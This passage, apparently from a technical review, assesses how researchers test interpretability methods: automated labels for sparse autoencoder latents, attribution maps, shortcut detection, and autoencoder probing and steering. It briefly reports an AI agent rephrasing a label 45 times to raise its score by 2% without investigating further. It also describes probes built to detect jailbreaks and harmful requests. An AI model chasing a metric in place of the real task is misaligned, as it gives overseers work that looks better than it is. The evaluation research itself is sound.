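Parkhamchuk and Payne suggest that the autoencoder limits how high the scores can go. A latent that merges several features, or covers only part of one, has no clean one-sentence description. As evidence, which they call weak, they point out that the best score from any of the three methods fell from 91.6% for the five latents that fired mostly on a single token to 76.7% for the five whose activity was most spread out.

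The experts' results aren't an upper limit, because Delphi scored 27 points higher on detection. A simple script that tried several styles of label and kept the highest-scoring one beat both Delphi and the agent. Some of that gain may be luck, since the script chose the best of several noisy results, but it suggests that Delphi and the agent hadn't reached a limit either. The drop for spread-out latents could also occur because their labels are harder for Haiku to apply.

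Results for individual latents suggest that the scorer and the score were at fault. Delphi's label for one latent, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5% on detection. The experts' label, which also covered "thus far" and "to date", scored 59%. If the longer label is correct, a perfect scorer would do at least as well with it. Either the experts were wrong about the extra phrases or Haiku, the scorer, couldn't apply their label. A program that searches for the three phrases could quickly show which.

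The experts wrote that another latent anticipates a next word related to applications. Their label scored 55%, while Delphi's description of the input scored 85.5%. Detection measures only where a latent fires, so correctly describing its effect on the output doesn't raise a label's score. The agent had a tool for finding such effects but rarely used it, apparently because the results didn't improve its score. In one run it rephrased a label 45 times to try to gain 2%, without investigating the latent further.

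On the embedding score, which uses a text-embedding model instead of asking Haiku to apply the label, the experts were less than 2 points behind. The small gap is also consistent with a problem in applying the labels, though this score may be too coarse to separate the experts' labels from the others. On balance, the study is better evidence that detection and fuzzing penalize careful labels than that the autoencoder limits the score.

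### Checking the latent without a label

A tester can find out whether the latent itself is the limiting factor by leaving out the label. In *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) showed people four passages that activate a latent and one that doesn't, and asked them to find the intruder. On 105 latents from autoencoders for a small language model, people were right 64% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. They scored above 80% on a third of the latents and below 30% on only one in seven.

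Most of these latents therefore had a pattern that people could recognize, although the people in the experiment were the researchers themselves. Human accuracy correlated at 0.77 with fuzzing scores but only 0.48 with detection scores, which makes detection a poor guide to whether a latent is interpretable. Running this test on the 27 latents in the SPAR study would help decide between the two readings. If people could find the intruder for the low-scoring latents, the autoencoder would be a less likely cause of the low scores.

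A latent can have a clear pattern and still fail to fire on many texts that fit it. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested this by giving a language model 15 passages that activate a latent and asking for ten similar ones. The latent's sensitivity is the share of the new passages on which it fires. They describe this as measuring sensitivity "as if we had a perfect explanation", because the model writes the new passages directly from the examples.

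They applied the test to an autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B with about a million latents. Among 1,347 latents with label scores of at least 0.9, 82 (about 6%) fired on at most half of the new passages, and 23 fired on at most a fifth. The new passages might have been bad imitations, so people compared some of those that failed to activate the latent with the originals, without knowing which were which. They rated 79% of these failures as indistinguishable from the latent's activating passages, compared with 83% of real activating passages.

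Low sensitivity limits how precise any label can be. If a latent fires on only half the texts that fit its pattern, a label that describes the pattern perfectly will still be wrong about the other half. One known cause is absorption, in which a latent for mathematics does not fire on algebra because a more specific latent fires instead. Average sensitivity was lower in larger autoencoders, falling from 0.92 to 0.94 with 65,000 latents to 0.85 to 0.87 with a million. These averages cover only latents that fire fairly often and respond to short excerpts, a restriction that excluded 79% of the latents in the largest autoencoders.

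In early trials, adding an automated label to the examples made the new passages less likely to activate the latent. Tian and colleagues think this happened because some labels were too general.

### How accurate labels would need to be

A label score of 0.8 or 0.9 means little unless you know what accuracy a particular use requires. EleutherAI worked out the accuracy required for the ambitious use of replacing the autoencoder's encoder with a language model that reads the labels and predicts every latent's activity.

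The ceiling was Gemma 2 9B with the real activations at one layer replaced by the autoencoder's reconstruction. This comparison is generous because the reconstruction already harms the model. In earlier work on GPT-4, inserting an autoencoder reduced performance to that of a model trained with 90% less compute.

EleutherAI then kept only some of the latents active on each token, at their true strengths, and measured how much the model's predictions changed. Keeping the strongest 20% gave a difference of the same order of magnitude as keeping all of them. When the latents were chosen at random, most of them were needed to get a similar result. A labeling system could therefore miss many weak latents without much harm, but not the strong ones.

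Next, Llama 3.1 8B used the labels to predict which latents were active at the end of a passage. It identified 42% of the active ones, and the much larger Llama 3.1 70B identified 44%. Giving the smaller model each label's detection score raised its result to 57%, so the scores help show which labels to trust. Even when the model identified more than half of the active latents, missing a few of the strongest could ruin the predictions.

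False alarms were a bigger obstacle. The autoencoder had about 131,000 latents, of which about 50 were active at a time. If a model is right about 90% of the inactive latents, it wrongly switches on

0.10 × 131,000 ≈ 13,000

latents, compared with about 21 that it correctly identifies at a 42% success rate. At 99.9% there would still be about 131 false alarms, and at 99.99% about 13. EleutherAI concluded that labels would need accuracy in this range. The predicted strengths were also poor, with correlations of only 0.16 to 0.21 with the true values, even though the model had to consider only latents that were really active.

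Newer language models may apply labels better than Llama 3.1 did, but the limit on false alarms would remain because it comes from the number of inactive latents.

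## Testing attribution maps

An attribution map scores each part of a single input by how much it mattered to the network's output, whereas a neuron label describes one unit across many inputs. People make three claims about these maps: they reflect how the model works, they can confirm a flaw someone already suspects, and they can reveal a flaw nobody suspected. A method can pass a fair test of one claim and fail a test of another.

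### Three kinds of map

The plain gradient map scores each part by the size of the derivative ∂y/∂xᵢ. Integrated gradients adds up the derivatives along a straight path from a baseline b, such as a black image, to the real input x:

Aᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂y/∂xᵢ (b + t(x − b)) dt

Perturbation methods change parts of the input and measure how the output changes. LIME fits a simple linear model to the outputs for many altered copies of the input. SHAP approximates each part's average contribution over every possible order of adding the parts.

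The capped sum from earlier shows the difference. The output y is x₁ + x₂, capped at 1. Both inputs are 1, and the baseline is 0.

| Method | Score for each input | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | A small change leaves y at 1 |
| Removing one input at a time | 0 | The other input keeps y at 1 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5 | The derivative is 1 for half the path, then 0 |
| SHAP | 0.5 | An input adds 1 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second |

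The scores from integrated gradients and SHAP add up to 1, the full difference between the output and its baseline value. This property, called completeness, is a large part of their appeal, but it also has a drawback.

### Randomization tests

In 2018 Adebayo and colleagues proposed two tests that any map should pass if it depends on what the model learned. As *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) explains, one test replaces the model's trained weights with random ones and compares the maps before and after. The other trains a second model on shuffled labels and compares its maps with those of the original model. In both tests, the maps should differ a lot.

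Many attribution methods failed this test. Guided backpropagation is a variant of the gradient map that drops negative values on the way back through the network. According to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), it gave similar maps even after the whole network was randomized. Only the plain gradient and Grad-CAM, which scores coarse regions of an image, passed. The results partly depended on how the maps were compared. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) notes that for some methods, maps that looked almost the same to a person differed on a numerical score.

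These are hoop tests. Failing one is serious, but a map can change with the weights and still highlight the wrong things.

### Controlling the model's reasoning

Many evaluations check whether a map highlights the object the model is supposed to recognize. This assumes that the model relies on the object alone, but some fish classifiers also used people's fingers.

In *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022) removed the assumption by choosing the rule that determined the correct answer. Their images had a black background and could contain a letter, a large box and a small box. Under one rule, the answer was 1 only if both boxes were present. They trained a network on all 12 combinations of objects and tested it on new images of each. By comparing images that differed in only one object, they could confirm which objects changed the prediction.

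The main score was the share of a map's total importance that fell on the relevant objects, and a share above half counted as a success. For example, a map succeeds if 60% of its importance falls on the two boxes, 25% on the letter and 15% on the background.

When the rule involved one object, most methods succeeded on average, but the plain gradient did not, even though it had passed both randomization tests. One version of DeepLIFT, which compares each neuron's activity with its activity on a baseline input, was the only method to succeed on every combination that contained both relevant and irrelevant objects.

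Five other rules involved several objects. Only one method succeeded on every combination for any of these rules, and it did so for just one rule. That method was a variant of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides the output among the neurons layer by layer. Maps from integrated gradients highlighted nearly every object whatever the rule, so nobody could have worked out the rule from them.

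Kim and colleagues call their results roughly "an optimistic upper bound" on real-world performance. Scores fell further when they replaced the black background with photographs of baseball stadiums.

An attribution map also can't highlight an object that isn't in the image, even when its absence determines the output, as when the two-box rule gives 0 because a box is missing. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, found a similar weakness when they applied attribution methods to sparse autoencoder latents in GPT-2 Small, using pairs of texts that differed by a known change in sentiment. The methods found inserted signals with an AUROC of 0.792, but deleted ones with only 0.520, barely better than guessing.

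### Is it an error to highlight a suppressor?

Even when everyone knows exactly how a model works, they may disagree about the correct map. Suppose a model should predict a signal z from two sensors, which read x₁ = z + d and x₂ = d, where d is noise unrelated to z. The perfect linear model is

f(x) = x₁ − x₂ = (z + d) − d = z

Suppose a model predicts a target z from two inputs, x₁ = z + d and x₂ = d, where d is noise uncorrelated with z. The model x₁ − x₂ recovers z exactly. Its weights, 1 and −1, are equal in size, even though x₂ has no correlation with the target. Statisticians call x₂ a suppressor because the model uses it to cancel the noise in x₁. If z is 1 and d is 3, multiplying each input by the model's derivative with respect to it gives scores of 4 for x₁ and −3 for x₂.

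*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) gives a medical example. A model might detect epilepsy from activity in one brain region and use a probe in an unaffected region to remove noise. A map that highlights both regions could make a doctor think both are involved in the disease.

Some researchers therefore count this as an error. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) argues that a feature should count as important only if it is statistically related to the target. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) adds the practical objection that a method that highlights suppressors can't distinguish them from misleading cues that do correlate with the target, such as a watermark that appears mostly on one class of image.

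The opposite answer is that the model does use x₂. Raising x₂ by 1 lowers the output by 1, and if the second sensor broke and always read 0, every prediction would be wrong by d. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) calls an attribution faithful if it predicts the effects of interventions within a set tolerance, provided that training prepared the model for such interventions. If training prepared the model for changes to x₂, a map that gives x₂ a score of zero is unfaithful.

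No single score for x₂ can satisfy both sides. The "pattern" method, for instance, scores each input by its covariance with the model's output:

Cov(x₁, f) = Cov(z + d, z) = Var(z)

Cov(x₂, f) = Cov(d, z) = 0

A map that highlights only x₁ correctly shows that only x₁ is related to the target, but it doesn't show that changing x₂ would change the prediction. Before scoring any maps, a tester has to decide whether they should show which inputs are related to the target or which inputs affect the prediction. Highlighting x₂ is an error in the first case but correct in the second.

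In *XAI-TRIS*, Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) planted shapes made of four blocks in noisy images and counted only the shapes' pixels as correct. In some images they smoothed the noise, which turned background pixels into suppressors, pixels that carry no information about the class on their own but help a model cancel noise. They tested sixteen attribution methods, and popular ones often did no better than random maps or simple edge detectors. They acknowledge that a model might use only part of a shape, so they included a score that doesn't penalize a map for leaving out some of the shape's pixels.

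Gjølbye and colleagues extended the pattern method to nonlinear models and called the result PatternLocal. It clearly beat the other attribution methods on the nonlinear versions of this benchmark. But edge detectors matched or beat it when the shapes were moved and rotated against smoothed noise, probably because the shapes had sharp edges. The test was also easier than real use, because the researchers tuned every method on separate images with known correct answers, which aren't available in practice.

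### What an impossibility theorem rules out

If an attribution map is used to make a claim about the model, it is natural to require that the map show how the output responds to a small change in a feature. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a large class of methods, including SHAP and integrated gradients, can't guarantee this.

The theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the model's output minus the average output over the baseline. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone.

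It also makes two assumptions:

- The feature can vary continuously around its current value, and the baseline includes values outside the small range that the question is about.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine the behavior in question inside that range with simple piecewise linear behavior outside it. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition.

Suppose someone uses only the map to decide which of two behaviors the model has near the input. Whatever rule they use,

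specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Here sensitivity is the worst-case chance of a correct answer for models with one behavior, and specificity is the worst-case chance for models with the other. No rule can guarantee a better combination of the two than guessing, such as flipping a coin, which gives 0.5 for both.

The proof keeps the model's behavior near the input fixed and changes it elsewhere to produce any desired score in the map. For example, take a model with one feature, an input of 1 and a baseline of 0. Completeness forces the score to be f(1) − f(0). The function f(x) = |x − 0.5| rises at 1, its negative falls, and a constant function is flat, but all three get a score of 0. The plain gradient correctly gives 1, −1 and 0. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient is reliable for small enough changes, but it can mislead about larger ones.

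The theorem covers every method with the two properties, however it is tuned, including methods that nobody has invented yet. A supporter can always blame a failed experiment on the tuning, because the experiment covers only the methods, settings and models that the researchers tried. But the theorem concerns the worst case, so it shows that misleading models exist, but not that training often produces them.

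Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of several real datasets and tested whether attribution methods could tell if raising a feature would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing. The plain gradient and LIME could do better on simple tables of data, but on images, where each feature was a single pixel, every method was close to guessing. The researchers recommend answering such questions more directly, by running the model on many altered inputs and measuring how the output changes.

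When two features carry almost the same information, equally good models may rely on either one. A feature ranking that is right about each model therefore can't be stable across models. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a general version of this result formally in the proof checker Lean.

### Confirming a flaw that someone already suspects

To test whether attribution maps can expose a flaw, researchers plant one and check that the model learned it. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) placed every bird in their training images against the sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. The trained model could tell the two backgrounds apart 97% of the time with no animal present, so it had clearly learned the background shortcut.

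One study compared 15 kinds of attribution map with two answer keys, using a measure of visual similarity that is 1 for identical images and near 0 for unrelated ones. The first key was the method's own map of the background without the animal, so a high score partly reflected the method's consistency. Every method scored between 0.78 and 0.98 on this key. The second key was stricter and put all the importance on the background. Most methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70 on it, but two scored below 0.08, including the one that had scored 0.98 on the first key.

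The researchers also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling animal classifiers. Participants saw each model's predictions and maps, then rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend it. With gradient maps, the median rating was 4 for a normal model and 2 for one that relied on backgrounds. With integrated gradients, it was 3 for both models. Most participants noticed that the flawed model's maps highlighted unexpected parts of the image, yet some still recommended it. They rejected a model trained on wrong labels more firmly, but mainly because its predictions were wrong.

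### Why success with a known flaw did not carry over

In the 2020 study, every image contained the planted background. *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) examines what happens when the user doesn't know what to look for. The experiments used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. One model learned to rely on a hospital tag added to hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty, and others learned to rely on a striped pattern or a blurred background.

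To check whether a model relied on the signal, the researchers added it to images the model had assigned to other classes. If more than 85% switched to the class linked to the signal, the model counted as flawed. A model counted as normal only if, for every signal and class, fewer than 10% switched.

The maps were then compared on three measures, again by visual similarity. The table gives the results for the tag on hand X-rays, including those for a stricter version of the false alarm measure.

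| Measure | What it compares | What a high score means | Gradient, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal | The flawed model's map of a tagged image, and the tag alone | The method finds the tag | 0.65–0.67 | 0.81 |
| Cause for concern | The flawed and normal models' maps of an image without the tag | The maps give no warning | 0.35–0.39 | 0.75 |
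| False alarm | The flawed and normal models' maps of a tagged image | A normal model looks flawed | 0.51–0.55 | 0.68 |
| False alarm, stricter | The normal model's map of a tagged image, and the tag alone | A normal model looks flawed | 0.46–0.56 | 0.61 |

(SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input.)

The known signal scores are less encouraging when compared with the last row, because maps of a normal model also highlighted the tag, although that model hardly used it. On the dog photographs, the plain gradient scored 0.71 for the flawed model and 0.76 for the normal one, so its maps matched the tag more closely for the normal model. Guided backpropagation found the tag best, but it also had the highest false alarm scores on the X-rays, as one might expect from a method that failed the randomization tests.

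The cause-for-concern scores are harder to interpret. The researchers conclude that the maps give no useful warning when the signal is unknown. But three of the four methods scored 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak similarity by the researchers' own rule of thumb, so the flawed model's maps did look different from a normal model's. The maps of two normal models might differ just as much, but none of the measures compares them.

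An attribution map can't highlight a tag that isn't in the image. To confirm the flaw, the user has to choose an image with the tag and make the map for the class linked to it, and both steps require already suspecting the tag. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes the same problem with a patch planted on pictures of sheep. When the model misclassified an image without the patch, Grad-CAM could not show the cause, but tracing the prediction back to the training images could. The blur was also hard to find because it has no distinctive shape, and the maps did not reliably reveal it even when the researchers knew it was there.

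A study with 200 people, half of whom had trained a machine learning model before, supports the pessimistic reading. The researchers told one group about possible misleading signals but did not tell the other. The table shows median ratings, where 5 means "definitely" recommend.

| Explanation shown | Normal model, uninformed | Normal model, informed | Flawed model, uninformed | Flawed model, informed |
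|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Uninformed people who saw maps gave the flawed model a 3, one point below the rating from people who saw no explanation. The maps may have raised some doubt, but not enough for people to reject the model. Informed people who saw maps also gave the flawed model a 3, so knowing about possible signals did not make them stricter. People rejected the flawed model only when they had TCAV, which measures how strongly the output depends on a concept chosen by the user, and already knew which concept to suspect.

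### Maps that follow what stands out

*Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) helps explain the false alarms with an experiment on three groups of models trained to distinguish cats from dogs. A translucent watermark appeared on 80% of dogs and 20% of cats in the first group's training images, on half of each in the second's, and on none in the third's. The first group's AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark no longer indicated the animal, which shows that these models had learned the shortcut.

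The five methods tested included integrated gradients and two forms of LRP. In all three groups, the watermark's area received about twice the average importance when the watermark was present and about the average when it was absent. The presence of the watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the area's importance, depending on the method. Whether the watermark had been informative or balanced in training explained only 2% to 3%.

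The researchers then reversed the color encoding so that bright pixels had low values, which left the pictures unchanged. For two of the methods, adding the watermark now lowered the area's importance. Their maps evidently depended on the size of the input numbers as well as anything the model had learned.

The maps may reflect some real influence of the watermark on the output. A model trained on balanced data might use the watermark as a suppressor, to correct for brightness, and models trained without the watermark also did slightly worse when it appeared. But the maps fail to distinguish a harmful shortcut from a harmless mark. The result also weakens the evidence from a well-known success in 2019, when researchers used LRP to discover that a classifier recognized horses by a photographer's watermark. The classifier did have that flaw, but the map might have highlighted the watermark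 even if the classifier had not relied on it.

### Which methods pass newer tests

The best recent results on hidden flaws come from methods that combine evidence from many inputs. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) notes that earlier work had found some shortcuts by clustering attribution maps, without knowing of them in advance, and proposes statistical tests across a whole dataset. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) planted five misleading sounds in training data, and the models learned to use four of them. A system that looked for recurring concepts in the explanations clearly identified three of the four and described the other, wind, only as a continuous sound. It raised no false alarms for models without a shortcut. Four shortcuts are too few to estimate a success rate, but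 this test does address the claim about unknown flaws.

*Which Modality Decides?* (2026) measures how much the image and the text each contributed to a decision by a model that takes both as input. At one threshold, its method flagged every planted image shortcut in the test and none of the inputs without one. The test included only cases in which the model had verifiably followed the shortcut. A flag shows that the balance between image and text is unusual but does not identify the flaw.

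Evidence on language models is less direct. According to *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026), earlier work found that AttnLRP, a version of LRP for transformers, gave the most faithful scores for input words. Researchers often measure faithfulness by removing words according to their scores and checking how the output changes. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) shows that one such test can favor methods that give higher scores on average. The test uses the scores to set each word's chance of staying in the text, so these methods keep more of the text and can look more faithful for that reason alone. A fair comparison has to keep the same amount of text for every method.

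Answer keys for language tasks can also rest on assumptions about the model. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) used a grammar parser to decide which words should matter and found that map quality differed between model families, perhaps because some models may not use grammar as the parser does. *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (2025) inserts an unrelated sentence about zebras into a coding prompt and treats any importance assigned to it as noise. Irrelevant text can still change a language model's answer, so a tester should first run the prompt with and without the sentence to see whether the answer changes.

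Such direct checks can also screen for shortcuts without an attribution map. *UNMASK* (2026) takes a cue that usually goes with one label, such as a word common in positive reviews, and collects the examples that contain the cue but have a different label. If the model still predicts the usual label more often than it does without the cue, *UNMASK* tests the cue further with edited texts.

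## Before ruling a method out

A failed test often has a possible explanation that wouldn't rule the method out. Five checks cover the most common explanations. They work best in this order, because tuning a method is pointless if nothing could pass the test.

1. Could anything have succeeded? An oracle, a supervised reference or a rival method should reach a passing score on the same data.
2. Did the researchers use the method in its best form, with as much tuning as its rivals received?
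3. Did they choose the right latents, layers and tokens?
4. Is the gap larger than the noise between repeated runs?
5. How wide is the verdict? A failure may rule out one trained network, a design, a way of using it or a whole aim.

In 2025, three teams tested whether sparse autoencoders help with practical jobs. All three found that other methods did the job better.

### Probing where autoencoders should have an advantage

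In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) expected autoencoders to help most when training data are poor. An ordinary probe fits a weight to each of an activation's thousands of dimensions, so it can easily fit chance patterns in a small sample. If a few latents correspond to real concepts, a probe that uses only those has fewer weights to fit and is less likely to pick up such patterns.

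They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a headline appeared on the front page. To make the tasks harder, they cut the training examples to as few as two, made one class as rare as 5%, flipped up to half of the labels, or changed the test examples, for instance by translating them. The autoencoder probes were sparse, each using 16 or 128 latents.

Their main comparison, the "quiver of arrows", imitates a practitioner who has several methods (the arrows) and picks the one that does best on validation data. The researchers measured the chosen method's AUROC on separate test data, first with five kinds of ordinary probe in the quiver, then again after adding the autoencoder probes.

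Adding a method to the set of candidates can make the result worse. Suppose the best ordinary probe scores 0.90 on the validation data and 0.88 on the test data, while an autoencoder probe scores 0.91 and 0.86. A practitioner who chooses by validation score picks the autoencoder probe, which scores 0.02 lower on the test data.

With plenty of clean data, the practitioner would have picked an autoencoder probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average result fell slightly. With few examples or unbalanced classes, the practitioner would have picked one on up to 40 tasks, with no average improvement. Choosing probes by validation score doesn't suit noisy labels or changed test examples, because the validation data no longer resemble the test data. For those cases, the researchers compared one autoencoder probe directly with logistic regression. The autoencoder probe did no better with noisy labels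 and did worse on the changed examples.

Anthropic researchers reported in 2024 that autoencoder probes slightly outperformed ordinary ones when they used each latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt. Kantamneni and colleagues had used only the last token in their probes. Switching to the highest values helped at first, raising the share of datasets on which autoencoder probes won from 2.2% to 19.6%.

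But the ordinary probes in this comparison still read only the last token. The researchers therefore added an ordinary probe that learns which tokens to read:

score = Σ aₜ(v·hₜ), with aₜ = exp(q·hₜ) / Σₛ exp(q·hₛ)

Here hₜ is the activation at token t, q determines how much weight each token gets, and v measures the property. Suppose only the second of three tokens reveals the property, so that q·h is 0, 3 and 0, and v·h is −1, 4 and −1. The second token gets 91% of the weight and the score is about 3.5, whereas a last-token probe would give −1.

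Adding this probe to the comparison reduced the autoencoders' share of wins to 8.7%. The paper mentions 60 datasets, but the three percentages match 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46. These wins are too few to show whether the autoencoders retain a small advantage.

The study does well on the second check. The researchers tried autoencoders of many sizes and sparsity levels, repeated the main experiments on a second language model, and compared eight architectures. Newer architectures did slightly better, but the improvement was much smaller than the variation in the results.

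On the third check, one failure came from the latent itself. A latent for the phrase "living room" had an AUROC of 0.99 on English sentences but 0.64 on their French translations, because it didn't fire on the French phrase at all. Dropping seemingly irrelevant latents improved the probes for two tasks by 0.024 and 0.052, much less than they had lost when the test examples changed.

The first check is the weakest point, because the ordinary probes show that the tasks are solvable but not that anything could beat those probes. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that even the model's true features might offer only a mild advantage, and they suggest experiments on toy models with known features. A direct check would be to repeat the comparison on synthetic activations with planted features, using an oracle's latents. If the oracle can't beat logistic regression either, the original failure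 is weak evidence that the tested latents are poor.

### A safety task with a nearly perfect rival

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind chose a task with practical value for safety, detecting harmful requests. Many requests included a jailbreak, text designed to get around a model's refusals. The team trained probes on some jailbreaks and tested them on others. The new test data also included harmless requests that looked harmful, such as an instruction to repeat a dangerous-sounding prompt in capitals. The researchers expected a few good latents to carry over to the new data better than an ordinary probe, which might rely on accidental patterns.

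Instead, an ordinary linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar kinds of request and 0.999 on the new ones. No single latent could fit even the training data. About 20 latents together could, but they did clearly worse on the new data.

The linear probe's success shows that the task was solvable, which satisfies the first check. The probe did so well that the autoencoders could not have beaten it. Their failure still counts against them, because the team would have taken it as a good sign if they had come close to the probe's performance in a different way.

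On the second check, the researchers suspected that the autoencoders were at a disadvantage because they had not been trained on the model's own replies in conversations. The autoencoders came from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection for its Gemma 2 models. Fine-tuning them on such conversations closed about half the gap.

A poor choice of latents can't explain all of the remaining gap. The team also trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction, which uses every latent. On the new data, this probe scored 0.048 below the probe on the original activations, or 0.039 below after fine-tuning. On familiar data, the difference was about 0.002. The autoencoders had discarded information that mattered mainly on new data, so a test on familiar data alone would have missed the problem.

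The team acknowledged that this comparison probably understates what the autoencoders contributed. It had used latents to find flaws in its training data, for instance that only the harmless examples contained questions, and correcting these flaws probably helped the ordinary probe too. The researchers also came to doubt that even a perfect autoencoder should outperform the ordinary probe. "Harmful intent" may be a fuzzy category that depends on who writes the labels, and a few of the model's own concepts may not be enough to express it. They also noted that the experiment may have been too noisy to distinguish different ways of fine-tuning.

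Smith and colleagues gave basic research on sparse autoencoders lower priority after this project. They didn't think their probing results alone justified that decision, and also cited the other two tests described here and a negative result on making models forget knowledge. They still expected autoencoders to be useful for exploring puzzling behavior, and said they might return to the research if its core problems became easier to solve. In December 2025 Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, a new collection of autoencoders and related tools for its Gemma 3 models.

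### Steering with a single latent

Steering means changing a model's activations while it writes, so that a chosen concept appears in the text. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared ways of doing this on two layers of each of two Gemma 2 models, with 500 concepts per layer. The concepts were automated labels of autoencoder latents, so each came with a latent to steer with. The researchers added the latent's direction d to the activation:

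h′ = h + αd

They chose the strength α separately for each concept, using five instructions to choose it and five others to test it. A language model then rated each response from 0 to 2 for the concept (C), for following the instruction (I) and for fluency (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

or 0 if any rating is 0. For example, when researchers later steered a model toward alcohol and asked it how to say "good evening" in French, it answered "Bonsoir" and added a warning about drinking. With ratings of 2, 2 and 1, this response scored 1.5.

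The table also shows how well each method detected the concepts in text. The results are averages over the four layers.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, which fine-tunes a small set of added weights | Not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, one direction trained to detect and steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
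| Autoencoder, latent from the automated label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder, latent chosen with labeled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

ReFT-r1 also steers by adding a single direction, and it scored more than three times as high as the autoencoder. These models therefore contain directions that steer well, which satisfies the first check.

Choosing latents with labeled examples removed most of the autoencoders' shortfall in detection but didn't improve steering. A direction that detects a concept may be poor at producing it, as was also true of the linear probe. Wu and colleagues tried holding the latent at a chosen value instead of adding its direction, but the average score fell to 0.088. They warned that poor automated labels were at least partly responsible for the autoencoders' results.

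### What the replies changed

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argued that the benchmark had used the wrong latents. Some latents mainly respond to the input and barely affect the model's output. To find latents that do affect the output, they amplified each one on a neutral prompt, "In my experience," and checked whether the words associated with its direction became more likely. They then removed the latents that had little effect. The table shows steering scores on the larger model.

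| Result | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, original test | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Autoencoder, rerun without the filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Autoencoder, rerun with the strictest filter | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1, original test | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA, original test | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting, original test | 1.075 | 1.072 |

The filter clearly helped, especially at layer 20. But at layer 31, three quarters of the improvement appeared before Arad and colleagues applied the filter. Their rerun used a different language model as judge and probably different instructions, but they copied the rivals' scores from the original test. These changes might have raised ReFT-r1's score too, so the autoencoders' lead over it at layer 31 is weak evidence.

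Changing the judge and instructions moved the autoencoder's score by 0.10 at one layer and 0.25 at the other, both more than its average gap of 0.07 to the difference method in the original test. This fails the fourth check, and repeated runs within one study wouldn't reveal the problem.

The filter also removes concepts from the test instead of finding better latents for them. A high average over the remaining concepts is little help to someone who wants to steer toward a removed one.

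Other work supports the criticism that the choice of latents matters. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 autoencoders with five architectures and compared their label scores with their steering scores. The rank correlation was 0.30, so the two scores put about 65% of pairs of autoencoders in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. Choosing latents by how much they changed the model's confidence in its next word improved steering by 52.5% over the filter of Arad and colleagues. This gain may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers tested several groups of latents for each autoencoder and kept the best. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also finds that the latents with the highest statistical scores aren't the best choice for steering.

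Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) went further, claiming in the subtitle of *Steering LLMs?* that autoencoders "can outperform simple baselines". They changed most parts of the test.

| Part of the test | Original test | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts | Automated labels of latents | Tags on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball" |
| Latent for each concept | The one the label described | The one that best matched the tag on labeled posts and passed an output filter |
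| Selection | 500 concepts per layer | The 50 best pairs of tag and latent |
| Strength | Best of 14, using 5 instructions | Best of 20, cross-validated on 20 instructions |
| Intervention | Adds the latent's direction | Fixes the latent at a chosen value |
| Layers of Gemma 2 9B | 20 and 31 | 17 and 32 |
| Rivals tested on the new concepts | – | Prompting only |

Jørgensen and Hansen say that the original test used one strength for every latent, but Wu and colleagues describe choosing a strength for each concept. A better choice of strength therefore probably explains less of the improvement than the reply suggests.

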